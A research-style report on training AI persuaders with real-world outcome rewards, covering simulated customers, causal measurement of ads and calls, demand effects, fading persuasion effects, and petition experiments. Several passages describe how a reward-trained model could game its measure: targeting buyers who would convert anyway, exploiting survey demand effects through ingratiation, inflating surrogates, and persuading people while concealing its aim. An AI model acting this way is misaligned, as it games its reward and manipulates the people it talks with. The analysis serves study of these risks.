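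Training a persuader requires harder predictions, because the program has to rank several drafts of the same appeal, while the 0.85 correlation covers effects from many different experiments. Suppose that forecast errors are independent and about the same size everywhere. With a correlation of 0.85, the forecast picks the larger of two effects about 82% of the time. If the drafts' effects vary only a quarter as much as those in the archive, the correlation drops to about 0.37, and the forecast picks the better draft about 62% of the time. That might be enough to learn from if the simulator's mistakes were random, but many of them are probably consistent.

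The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states another objection. Suppose a simulation gave an average agreement of 57 for both readers of the school-meals appeal and the control group, when the real averages were 62 and 54. Both simulated averages would look fairly realistic, but the simulated effect would be zero instead of eight points. Ashokkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing effects directly. Accuracy also varies by subject, according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025). Models can predict many field experiments in economics but are less reliable when gender, ethnicity or social norms are involved.

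The best comparison with real buying decisions suggests that simulated customers show interest too easily. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave Claude the beginning of a real conversation and the customer's profile, and asked it to write the customer's next message. An AI model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

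Among customers who never paid, 25% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 14% of simulated ones. Customers seemed to be considering a purchase in 22% of real messages and 40% of simulated ones. One real customer wrote "Busy" where the simulated customer asked "How much?"

The difference between real and simulated customers depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones showed the customer considering the purchase. After a neutral question, the shares were about 4% and 5%. A persuader trained on the simulated reactions would therefore learn to pitch too often.

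Chen also told Claude that it could be uninterested or impatient. With that instruction, the simulated messages scored 0.10 points too high for people who never paid and 0.19 too low for those who did, on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem.

This conclusion seems too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show the same pattern. Its input would be only the conversation so far, whereas Chen sorted customers by what they did later. Customers who are about to leave tend to write colder messages, and their earlier messages don't fully predict this. Weighted by the actual numbers of buyers and non-buyers, the average error was about 0.31 points with the original prompt and 0.02 with the new one. However, Chen studied reactions to sales pitches only with the original prompt, so the new one may not have corrected the error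 that matters most for training. The data also come from one company in one country, and no person checked the AI model's classifications.

Developers can improve simulators by training them on real answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for unseen studies matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the original model's did. A simulator built this way resembles a reward model trained on human outcomes, and is probably also less reliable on unfamiliar messages.

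Testing a simulator-trained persuader on people is much cheaper than training it on them, because the test needs only one comparison. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 1,100 people in each group would be enough to detect a three-point advantage over the untrained model. Han and colleagues, Cheng and You, and Zeng and colleagues did not run such a test, so their gains show only that language models can learn to persuade other language models.

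## Whether the message caused the outcome

Testing messages on real customers avoids the errors of a simulator, but it does not by itself show whether a message caused a purchase. A shop can record every purchase that follows an email, yet some of those customers would have bought anyway. The incremental effect of a message is the number of conversions that would not have happened without it.

### Rewarding sales that would have happened anyway

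Suppose a shop can email either its regular customers or people who have only browsed its website.

| Recipients | Buy without the email | Buy with it | Purchases per 10,000 emails | Incremental purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 8% | 8.5% | 850 | 50 |
| Browsers | 1% | 2% | 200 | 100 |

The regular customers make over four times as many purchases as the browsers, but emailing the browsers produces twice as many extra purchases. A model that chose the recipients and got a reward for each purchase would learn to email the regular customers. In conversations, a model could learn to focus on people who already sound ready to buy. Human salespeople do this too, which makes extra effort look more effective in sales records than it is.

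If the model only writes the text, random assignment removes most of the problem. When two texts go to random samples of the same customers, the people who would have bought anyway raise both purchase rates by about the same amount. They cancel out when the rates are compared, as the product and image did in Meta's paired advertisements. The shop can therefore rank the texts by raw purchase rate without a control group.

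Comparing sales from two texts shows which one persuades more people only if the shop counts every purchase. Many advertising systems count only the purchases they can link to an ad, for example because the ad was the last one the customer clicked. Suppose the shop shows each text to a different group of 10,000 people, and 150 people in each group would buy anyway. Text A persuades 20 more people to buy, and 30 of the 150 also click on it. Text B, "Your basket is waiting", persuades only 10 more, but 90 of the 150 click on it. Suppose also that everyone who is persuaded clicks. The system then credits A with 50 sales and B with 100, although A's group made 170 purchases and B's made 160. A model trained on the credited sales would learn to write texts that get clicks from people who would buy anyway.

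### An automated caller at ByteDance

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, measured both raw and incremental conversions. They built an automated caller for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app Douyin. The caller phones customers and offers them coupons for interest-free loans. They trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on another AI model's judgements of its replies and on how similar those replies were to reference replies. They used conversions only to test the finished system.

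In one experiment, researchers randomly split a list of customers between human callers and an automated caller, and compared both groups with customers nobody called. The automated caller's conversion rate was about 89% of the human callers' rate, but its incremental effect, measured against the uncalled customers, was only about 60% of theirs.

Together, these two figures reveal how many customers would have converted without a call. Let H be the human callers' conversion rate and N the rate with no contact. The automated caller's rate is 0.89H, so

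(0.89H − N) / (H − N) = 0.60

0.89H − N = 0.60H − 0.60N

0.29H = 0.40N

N = 0.725H

About 73 of every 100 conversions by the human callers would therefore have happened without a call. The automated caller had 89 conversions from the same number of customers, but only 16 or 17 of them resulted from the calls. Both published figures are approximate. If the 60% figure is really between 55% and 65%, about 69 to 76 of every 100 conversions by the human callers would have happened without a call.

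The paper's tables can't confirm this, because they report only percentage gains over an older, scripted caller and give no conversion rate for customers who weren't contacted. But the gains suggest that many customers converted unaided. In a separate 14-day test, the new caller raised conversions by 30.09% among customers who answered the phone and by 16.53% overall. If both callers got through equally often and missed calls had no effect, then 55% (16.53/30.09) of the scripted caller's conversions came from customers who answered, and the other 45% came from people it never spoke to.

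Many of the customers ByteDance called might also plausibly have converted without a call. Some customers in the 14-day test had left the app partway through an operation, and ByteDance had selected others partly for their likelihood of buying. A reward for raw conversions would likewise encourage a model to select people who were already likely to buy.

### Estimating the effect without an experiment

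A company with years of sales records could try to estimate how many sales a message caused by comparing people who saw it with similar people who didn't. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested this method in *Close Enough?* using 663 randomized experiments on Facebook ads in the United States. They set the control groups aside and tried to reproduce each experiment's result by comparing people who saw the ad with people who were eligible to see it but never did.

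The data included more than 5,000 pieces of information about users, among them Facebook's own predictions of who would respond. Propensity score matching compares people who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning predicts both who sees the ad and who converts, and uses these predictions to adjust the comparison. The table shows the median lift, where lift is the number of extra conversions caused by the ad as a percentage of those that would have happened anyway.

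| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overestimated the lift for purchases and other late outcomes, with a median estimate almost five times too high. The errors varied a lot between campaigns, so a company can't correct them by dividing every estimate by five. If an ad's lift is 5%, the ad caused only about one in 21 conversions among people who saw it. The other 20 would have happened anyway, and a method can easily credit some of them to the ad by mistake.

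People who saw the ads differed from those who didn't in ways the data could not fully capture. They tended to use the internet more, and Facebook's system favored people it predicted would convert. The system also updated its predictions throughout each campaign, and Gordon and colleagues explain that platforms typically don't keep the detailed auction records needed to reconstruct how it selected people. They doubt that advertisers or outside measurement firms could do better, since both usually have less data. A model trained on such estimates would be rewarded for the delivery system's ability to find buyers.

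### Holdouts and predicted uplift

A holdout is a control group that the sender deliberately doesn't contact. On Facebook, the advertiser's ad still enters the auctions for people in the holdout group, but whenever it wins, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. The two groups therefore differ only in whether they can see the ad. Facebook absorbs the small difference in price between the two ads, and the advertiser gives up reaching part of its audience, typically 10% in these experiments.

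Holdouts also need a lot of people. The median experiment in *Close Enough?* included about 7.4 million, and still 40% of the results for late outcomes were not statistically significant. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain, 2018) provides sample-size calculations for such tests, including ones that compare campaigns with different audiences. Each of those campaigns needs its own holdout, so there are four groups instead of two. Subtracting one estimated effect from the other also doubles the variance, so each group needs twice as many people. The total is four times what a test of one campaign needs to detect a difference of the same size.

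A model that chooses recipients can still learn from a holdout. If the shop withholds the email from a random half of its customers, it can score each purchase as +2 if the customer got the email and −2 if not, and score everyone else 0. For the regular customers in the earlier example, the average score is 8.5% − 8% = 0.5%, which is the incremental effect. But individual scores have a standard deviation of about 57 percentage points, more than 100 times the effect.

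An uplift model reduces this noise by learning from past experiments which kinds of people respond to a message. It predicts each person's chance of buying with and without the message, and the difference is the predicted uplift. A developer could use the predicted uplift as a reward, but like other reward models, the uplift model would be least reliable for new kinds of message.

Models can also predict the effects of whole campaigns. The April 2026 version of *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) describes a model trained on 2,226 Meta experiments. The model uses facts known before a campaign, such as its budget, and results available afterwards, such as clicks and sales credited to the ads. On campaigns it had not seen, it explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for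 the usual last-click counts. Amazon already uses a version of the method, and Meta developed a similar one independently.

The model's accuracy depends on having many experiments to train on. It explained 37% of the variation when trained on 50 experiments and 72% when trained on 400. Even with the full data, it explained only 72% for advertisers that were not in its training data, and it did considerably worse at predicting results for a different year.

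Such a model is better suited to measuring campaigns than to training a writer. It distinguishes between campaigns that differ in product, budget and audience, whereas training a writer requires knowing which of two texts for the same product works better. The model also uses any correlation that improves its predictions, whether causal or not. Campaigns with many clicks may tend to have larger incremental sales even if the clicks don't cause the sales. A writer rewarded by this model could raise its score by writing text that gets more clicks but no more sales.

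### When the platform picks the audience

Comparing texts directly avoids the need to predict incremental effects, but only if similar people see each text. On advertising platforms, the audiences often differ because the delivery system predicts who will respond to each ad and shows it to those people. One version might go mostly to young men and another to older women. This problem, which researchers call divergent delivery, mixes the effect of the text with the effect of the audience.

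Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, compared the audiences within Meta ad experiments on 86 characteristics, including the data that Meta uses to target ads. They counted differences of more than 0.2 standard deviations. Only 0.16% of the differences were that large in 3,204 holdout experiments, compared with 22% in 181,890 A/B tests.

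Some advertisers had deliberately given their ads different audiences or budgets. But when Burtch and colleagues kept only tests with the same goal, audience, budget and bids for every version, large differences remained. They made up 5.07% of the total in tests where Meta's system optimized for awareness, and 14.4% in tests where it optimized for conversions, the outcome a shop cares about most.

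To isolate the effect of the text, an advertiser has to set the system to reach as many people as possible, whoever they are, fix where the ads appear, use identical settings for every version and show each person the ad about once. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the researchers' strictest conditions. Those three, 17 others from a longer period, and a purpose-built test with 1.8 million impressions showed no clear sign that the versions reached different kinds of people. Most of the researchers work for Meta, at least part-time, but their main finding is unfavorable to Meta's A/B tests as a way to compare texts.

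*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on how the comments under an ad affect behavior, shows what these precautions can involve. The researchers gave each version an equal budget, launched them together and tried to limit each person to one impression. They also ran the ads for several weeks, until nearly everyone in the chosen area had seen one. A training program that needs thousands of comparisons could not easily do the same. Showing ads to people regardless of their interest also produces fewer purchases, so each comparison needs more impressions.

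Burtch and colleagues point out that advertisers often want to know the combined effect of text and delivery, since the same system will deliver the winning ad. That makes sense for choosing an ad, but if the system happened to show the shorter texts to keener buyers, a writing model trained on the results could learn to write short texts even if length had no effect. Meta's training pairs for AdLlama may contain some of this error too, because matching the image, title and targeting doesn't ensure that the same kinds of people saw both texts.

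### Participants who give the answer that researchers want

In a survey, the developer can randomly assign who sees which message, so uneven delivery is not a problem. But participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly (a demand effect). A control group doesn't remove this effect, because someone who has just read an appeal for free school meals can guess what the next question is for, while someone who read about an unrelated subject probably can't.

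Most of the evidence suggests that this bias is modest. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five earlier experiments with more than 12,000 participants in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), and told some participants the purpose. Telling them had little effect on the results, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons that uses a similar survey method. It also cites research in which asking people's opinions both before and after a message gave much the same results as asking only afterwards.

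de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, hinted to participants which behavior they expected, to see how far answers could move. Across 11 tasks, they estimated that typical demand effects were at most about 0.13 standard deviations. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about three points. Much stronger hints moved answers by about 0.6 standard deviations, or 15 points, as the World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects*, a blog post about the research, reports.

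Even strong hints don't usually create a false finding. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) gave opposite hints to the two groups in each of four classic comparisons, and the hints never eliminated the result or reversed its direction. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

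*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) also reports some evidence from political persuasion, in an experiment that asked Americans to follow certain creators during the 2024 election. Most participants guessed that the study was about political attitudes. The researchers checked voting records and found that 28% of participants had claimed to vote but hadn't. The effect on political opinions was nearly the same for these people as for those who reported accurately, which suggests that a wish to look good did not produce it. However, people who lie about voting may not be the same people who try to please researchers.

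These studies tested ordinary messages, which nobody had trained to increase demand effects. A model rewarded for changes in survey answers could learn to increase them. It might make the desired answer obvious, or be so friendly that participants don't want to disappoint it. The 15-point effect of strong hints is larger than the 9.8-point average effect of the frontier models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so such a model may have a lot to exploit. Asking the questions in a separate survey, with no visible connection to the conversation, would make demand effects harder to exploit.

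### Which outcomes a developer can make causal

Clicks are the easiest outcome to attribute to a message, because nobody can click on a message they never received. A sale that follows a click might still have happened without the message. A platform can compare the clicks on different texts fairly if it controls who sees them. Attributing opinion change is also practical. A developer can randomly assign survey participants to texts and use the differences in opinion between the groups as the reward, with occasional checks for demand effects.

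A company that sends its own emails, runs its own app or makes its own calls can use purchases as a reward, since it can assign messages at random and count all sales. But random assignment doesn't remove the noise from people who would have bought anyway. Suppose 1.5% of customers buy without a message, and two texts raise that to 1.575% and 1.59%. By the usual sample-size formula, a reliable comparison takes about 11 million people per text. If nobody bought without a message, and the texts produced the same extra sales, it would take about 590,000. Less reliable comparisons can be enough for training, but they would still take about 19 times as many people as they would if nobody bought without a message.

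For most companies, training on clicks or predicted sales and testing the finished model with a holdout is therefore more realistic. The test would show whether training had increased sales, and it would require only one large experiment instead of thousands. Incremental purchases could serve as the training reward mainly for products that few people buy unprompted, or for a company with an enormous audience that it can randomize itself.

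## Delayed outcomes and effects that fade

Outcome rewards are harder to use when outcomes arrive late or don't last. A man who enquires about a car today may not order it for three weeks, and until then the training program can't distinguish him from someone who will never buy. A change of opinion may appear immediately but fade within months. Late outcomes mainly slow training. Fading effects could do more harm, because a model trained on immediate effects might learn the methods whose effects disappear soonest.

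### A car maker's 30-day wait

*SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that learned from delayed orders at a Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars. A small language model scores each potential customer based on their records and past conversations with sales staff. Each day, the staff concentrate on the 10,000 people with the highest scores. About 1.5% of potential customers place a firm order within 30 days.

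After those 30 days, the system calculates a reward for each person:

R = y × 1/log₂(r + 1) × (1 − τ/30)

Here y is 1 if the person ordered and 0 if not, r is the rank the model gave them, and τ is the number of days they took to order. If the person at the top of the list orders after 3 days, the reward is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the person at rank 1,000 orders after 15 days, the reward is about 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

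The last factor favors quick sales, which Zhang takes as a sign of strong intent. An order on day 30 gets zero reward, the same as no order, although the company presumably values it as much as one on day 3. A model trained with this formula to write messages might learn to rush customers.

SalesLoop updates its model once a month. To test it, the company randomly assigned 280 sales specialists in two provinces to use either SalesLoop or the same starting model without updates. Over 160 days and 16.5 million potential customers, the specialists using SalesLoop took 4.7% more orders in one province (p = 0.047) and 8.7% more in the other (p = 0.002).

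The timing of the gain suggests it came from the updates. Until the end of February, the two groups were almost level, with 1,380 orders for SalesLoop and 1,367 for the unchanged model. From March onwards, SalesLoop's specialists took 3,415 orders, 9.5% more than the other group's 3,120.

Part of that lead may have come from the unchanged model going out of date. However, an offline test suggests that fresh data alone would not have helped much. Retraining on recent data with an ordinary objective raised the share of buyers in the top 10,000 from 6.37% to 6.61%, while the full system reached 7.56%. Zhang also claims that the advantage compounds with each update, but the paper gives identical offline scores after one round and after four, so either one of the tables is wrong or the later rounds added nothing.

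SalesLoop only learned whom to call. The specialists did all the persuading, and the reward never changed what they said. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn from a reward that is rare and a month late, but only indirect evidence about persuasion. Choosing customers is also easier to learn from so few orders than choosing messages, because people differ enormously in how likely they are to buy a car, while two good sales messages would differ far less in their results. Even before any updates, the top tenth of the list contained 44% of the people who ordered within a week.

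The wait also limits how often a model can improve. A 160-day test has time for only about five monthly updates.

### People who have not bought yet

Advertisers also have to deal with delayed outcomes. A conversion can come anywhere from a few milliseconds to months after a click, according to *Display advertising* (2017). *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period afterwards. A developer who waits 30 days for complete results trains on old data, but one who trains immediately and counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure mislabels many future buyers.

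Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with this by adding a second model, which predicts how long conversions take. Suppose a person has a chance p of eventually buying, and a share F of eventual purchases normally arrives within the time that has passed. If the person hasn't bought yet, the chance that they still will is

p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

For someone with a 10% chance of buying, one day without a purchase lowers the chance to 0.1 × 0.41/(1 − 0.059), or about 4.4%, and it falls towards zero as the weeks pass. The training program can therefore treat a click without a purchase as a weak sign of failure at first and a stronger one as time passes. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, keep such models current without fully retraining them. They estimate how newly arrived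 conversions would change the model's parameters and adjust the parameters directly.

These methods aim to predict how many people will convert, but training a persuasive AI mostly requires knowing which text will do better. The first day's sales can show that if buyers respond to both texts at the same speed. Suppose text A eventually sells to 2.0% of readers, with 80% of the sales on the first day, and text B sells to 2.4%, with half on the first day. After one day, A leads by 1.6% to 1.2%. A correction that assumes the same delay for both texts multiplies both figures by the same factor, so A wrongly stays ahead. To rank them correctly, the developer would need to know how delays vary with the text, which requires complete results for at least some similar texts.

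### Early measures that stand in for late ones

Zhang suggests updating the model every week or even every day, using earlier signs of interest such as test-drive bookings and showroom visits. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) formally sets out how to combine such signs into a surrogate index, which predicts the delayed outcome.

Suppose a charity wants appeals that raise the most money over two years but doesn't want to wait that long. In its records of past donors, each extra £1 given in the first month is associated with £6 more over two years, and a newsletter sign-up is associated with £2 more. If a new appeal raises first-month giving by 10 pence per person and sign-ups by three percentage points, its predicted effect on two-year giving is 0.10 × £6 + 0.03 × £2 = £0.66 per person.

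In general, if S stands for the early outcomes, X for the person's background and Y for the late outcome, the surrogate index is the average Y among past people with the same S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the group that received the appeal minus the average in the control group. This estimate is correct only if the charity assigns the appeal at random (or adjusts for every relevant difference between the groups) and the relationship in the old records also holds for the new readers.

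The estimate also assumes surrogacy, which means that once the charity knows a reader's early outcomes and background, knowing whether she received the appeal doesn't help predict her later giving. For opinions, two similar people who both score 62 when first measured should have the same expected opinion six months later, even if a list of facts persuaded one of them and the other had no persuasive conversation.

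Surrogacy can easily fail. An appeal that shames people into giving £5 may leave them resentful, so they give less later than past donors who also gave £5 in their first month. The charity's old records may also exaggerate how much an early gift leads to later ones, because generous people give both early and late. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), hidden causes such as generosity make the index overestimate long-term effects. They can also produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change improves the early measure but worsens the late outcome.

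Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They used employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years in one location, based on records from three others. The estimate was close to the true nine-year result, and its standard error was 35% smaller. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests, because checking surrogacy requires some data that include the treatment, the early outcomes and the late outcome together.

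The most direct evidence on online businesses comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The experts broadly agreed that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the same measure. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

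This is encouraging for immediate rewards, but deciding whether a change helps is easier than ranking several good versions of it. Sigerson and colleagues also found little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time, partly because companies run few long experiments.

The exceptions they list are relevant to persuasion, since a model trained on clicks may learn to write clickbait. Facebook once switched off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. Pinterest found that adding notification badges to its app raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run.

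Training can also break a surrogate that used to work. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the platform starts sending notifications every seven days, day-7 activity rises but predicts day-60 activity much less well. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward, so it would probably inflate a surrogate in similar ways unless the developer kept checking it against the late outcome.

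The choice of early measure can determine whether training works. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which newspaper subscribers should get a discount. Rules learned from a surrogate index for 18-month revenue improved on the newspaper's existing practice. Rules learned from revenue in the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement, presumably because a discount costs money immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays.

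### AI against expert persuaders

By contrast, a developer can measure opinion change straight after a conversation, but the change may not last. The best evidence on how long it lasts comes from the four experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with expert humans. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026, and the last was the Save the Children experiment.

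In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions before and after a text chat with an AI model or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The researchers told the AI models to persuade by providing information. They offered the strongest human groups prizes of up to £1,000 and, in most cases, time to prepare.

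| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues. For the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by one point, which was not statistically significant.

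The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

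For the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, used facts about what a donation achieves. It raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. This ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is estimated more precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

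### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to a follow-up survey. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions again, typically ten months after their conversations. The table shows the effects for the conversations covered by the follow-up.

| Effect on agreement, in points | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval, later |
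|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up. About 69% of the participants returned, at similar rates whether they had talked with AI or with humans.

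Participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated. Those who had talked to the AI gave an estimated 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. A small lasting difference is possible, but it is unlikely to be more than about a third of the original 14.7 pence.

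Effects also shrank substantially in studies with shorter follow-ups. In the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month after one set of conversations and 42% after another. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes discussing Republicans' views on the environment with a chatbot, and most of the increase in their warmth towards Republicans had faded after a week. In OpenAI's tests of spoken conversations, the effect on party preference was only 0.8% a week later, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The studies used different models, subjects and questions, so their results can't be combined into a single curve showing how persuasion fades.

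Any demand effect would probably disappear once participants barely remembered the conversation, so some of the loss may not be forgetting. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the remaining 1.9 points are therefore hard to explain as a demand effect. For the same reason, it is unclear how much of the 11 points that vanished was ever a real change of opinion.

### Whether the immediate score picks the right methods

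Fading doesn't necessarily make the immediate score a bad reward. It can still train well if it ranks methods in the same order as their lasting effects. Write a message's lasting effect as

L = k × e

where e is the immediate effect and k is the share that lasts. If k is the same for every message, the order never changes, and it makes no difference to the ranking whether k is 90% or 14%.

If k, the share of the immediate effect that lasts, varies between conversations, the one with the largest immediate effect may not have the largest lasting effect. Suppose a conversation full of facts moves people 12 points and 10% of that lasts, while a conversation that gets people to work out their own reasons moves them 8 points and 25% lasts. The lasting effects are 1.2 and 2 points, but a model trained on the immediate score would learn to recite facts. The risk of ranking drafts wrongly grows as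 training goes on and the drafts become more alike. When one draft's immediate effect is only 5% larger than another's, the other has the larger lasting effect if its k is just over 5% higher.

The follow-up provides one comparison of this kind. AI was more persuasive than humans both straight after the conversations and months later. If AI and humans had each kept a seventh of their initial effect, the AI's lead would have shrunk from 5.6 points to about 0.8. The observed lead was 1.5 points, with a confidence interval that includes 0.8, so there is no sign that the AI's effects faded faster. They might have, because earlier research suggests that opinions people change without much thought tend to change back, and the AI's long, rapid messages left less time to think.

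This is only modest support for immediate rewards, because it comes from a single comparison between two very different kinds of persuader, with a gap far larger than the gap between two drafts from the same model. All the AI models in the opinion experiments used the same basic strategy of providing information, so the follow-up can't show whether the effects of facts last longer or shorter than those of stories or questions. For donations, it provides no ranking because neither lasting effect was detectable.

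Training directly on lasting opinions would avoid the question, but each comparison would need nearly 50 times as many people if the differences between messages shrink to a seventh along with the effects. Detecting what remains of a one-point difference ten months later would take over 460,000 people per message instead of about 10,000, plus extra recruits to replace those who don't return. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then. A one-month follow-up, with about 40% of the effect remaining, would take only six to eight times as many people as an immediate test.

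A developer could more realistically train on immediate answers and follow up a sample of people a month later. The developer could use the sample to check whether the ranking holds, or to build a surrogate index from signs that a change will last, such as how certain people are of their new opinion. As with any surrogate, the developer would have to repeat the check as the model learned new methods.

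How much it matters that an effect fades depends on what the sender wants. A charity making a one-off appeal keeps the money it collects at the end of the conversation even if the donor's enthusiasm is gone within a week, so the immediate donation is the right reward. A charity that wants people to give every year has no evidence yet that these conversations help. A political campaign that talks to voters in the summer needs the effect to last until they vote, or it would have to repeat the conversation closer to the election. Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

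## Whether opinions, donations and signatures measure the same skill

A message can change someone's opinion without getting them to act, or get them to sign a petition without changing their opinion. Opinions, donations and signatures are all real outcomes, but if this is common, none of them is the ground truth for persuasion the way a correct answer is for an equation. A model trained on changes of opinion could get much better at producing them without getting any better at raising money.

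Whether opinions, donations and signatures measure the same skill matters in practice because some are much cheaper to collect than others. If the messages that do best on one outcome also do best on the rest, a charity can train its model on survey answers and then use it for fundraising. Otherwise, the charity has to collect donation data to train the model.

### Opinions and actions after the same conversation

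The most direct evidence comes from the petition experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions and actions in the same people. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults gave 17,950 responses. Participants in the persuasion groups talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling. Each experiment used eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs.

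Before and after the conversation, participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it on seven-point scales. They could then sign the petition and help the organization in other ways.

| Action | Effect, September 2025 | Effect, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 points | 19.7 points |
| Sending charity money to the petition's organization when offered an alternative | 11.3 points | 6.1 points |
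| Share of their own bonus donated | 4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | 2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effect on clicking came partly from one petition, about child poverty, and was not significant without it. Opinions also changed in March 2026, when support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organization by 0.18.

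These averages show that AI conversations can change both opinions and actions. To find out whether the same kinds of conversation were best at both, the researchers compared groups within each experiment. The September experiment combined five AI models with three types of prompt, making 15 groups. One type told the model to give facts about the petition's subject, another told it to give facts about the organization, and the third was chosen at random from 200 prompts. Across the 15 groups, the correlation between the effects on petition support and on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasive strategies compared in the March experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

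One possible reason is that factual information affects opinions more than signing. Groups that said they learned more from the conversation also changed their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. In September, the prompt for facts about the subject raised petition support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but it raised signing by about the same amount as they did (12 points, compared with 13).

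In March, that factual prompt was again among the best for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. The best prompt for signing, at 23.7 points, described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them. The second best had the model help people plan when and where they would act (21.2 points), and the third best had it lead them through a series of growing commitments (20.6 points).

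### What a correlation near zero can rule out

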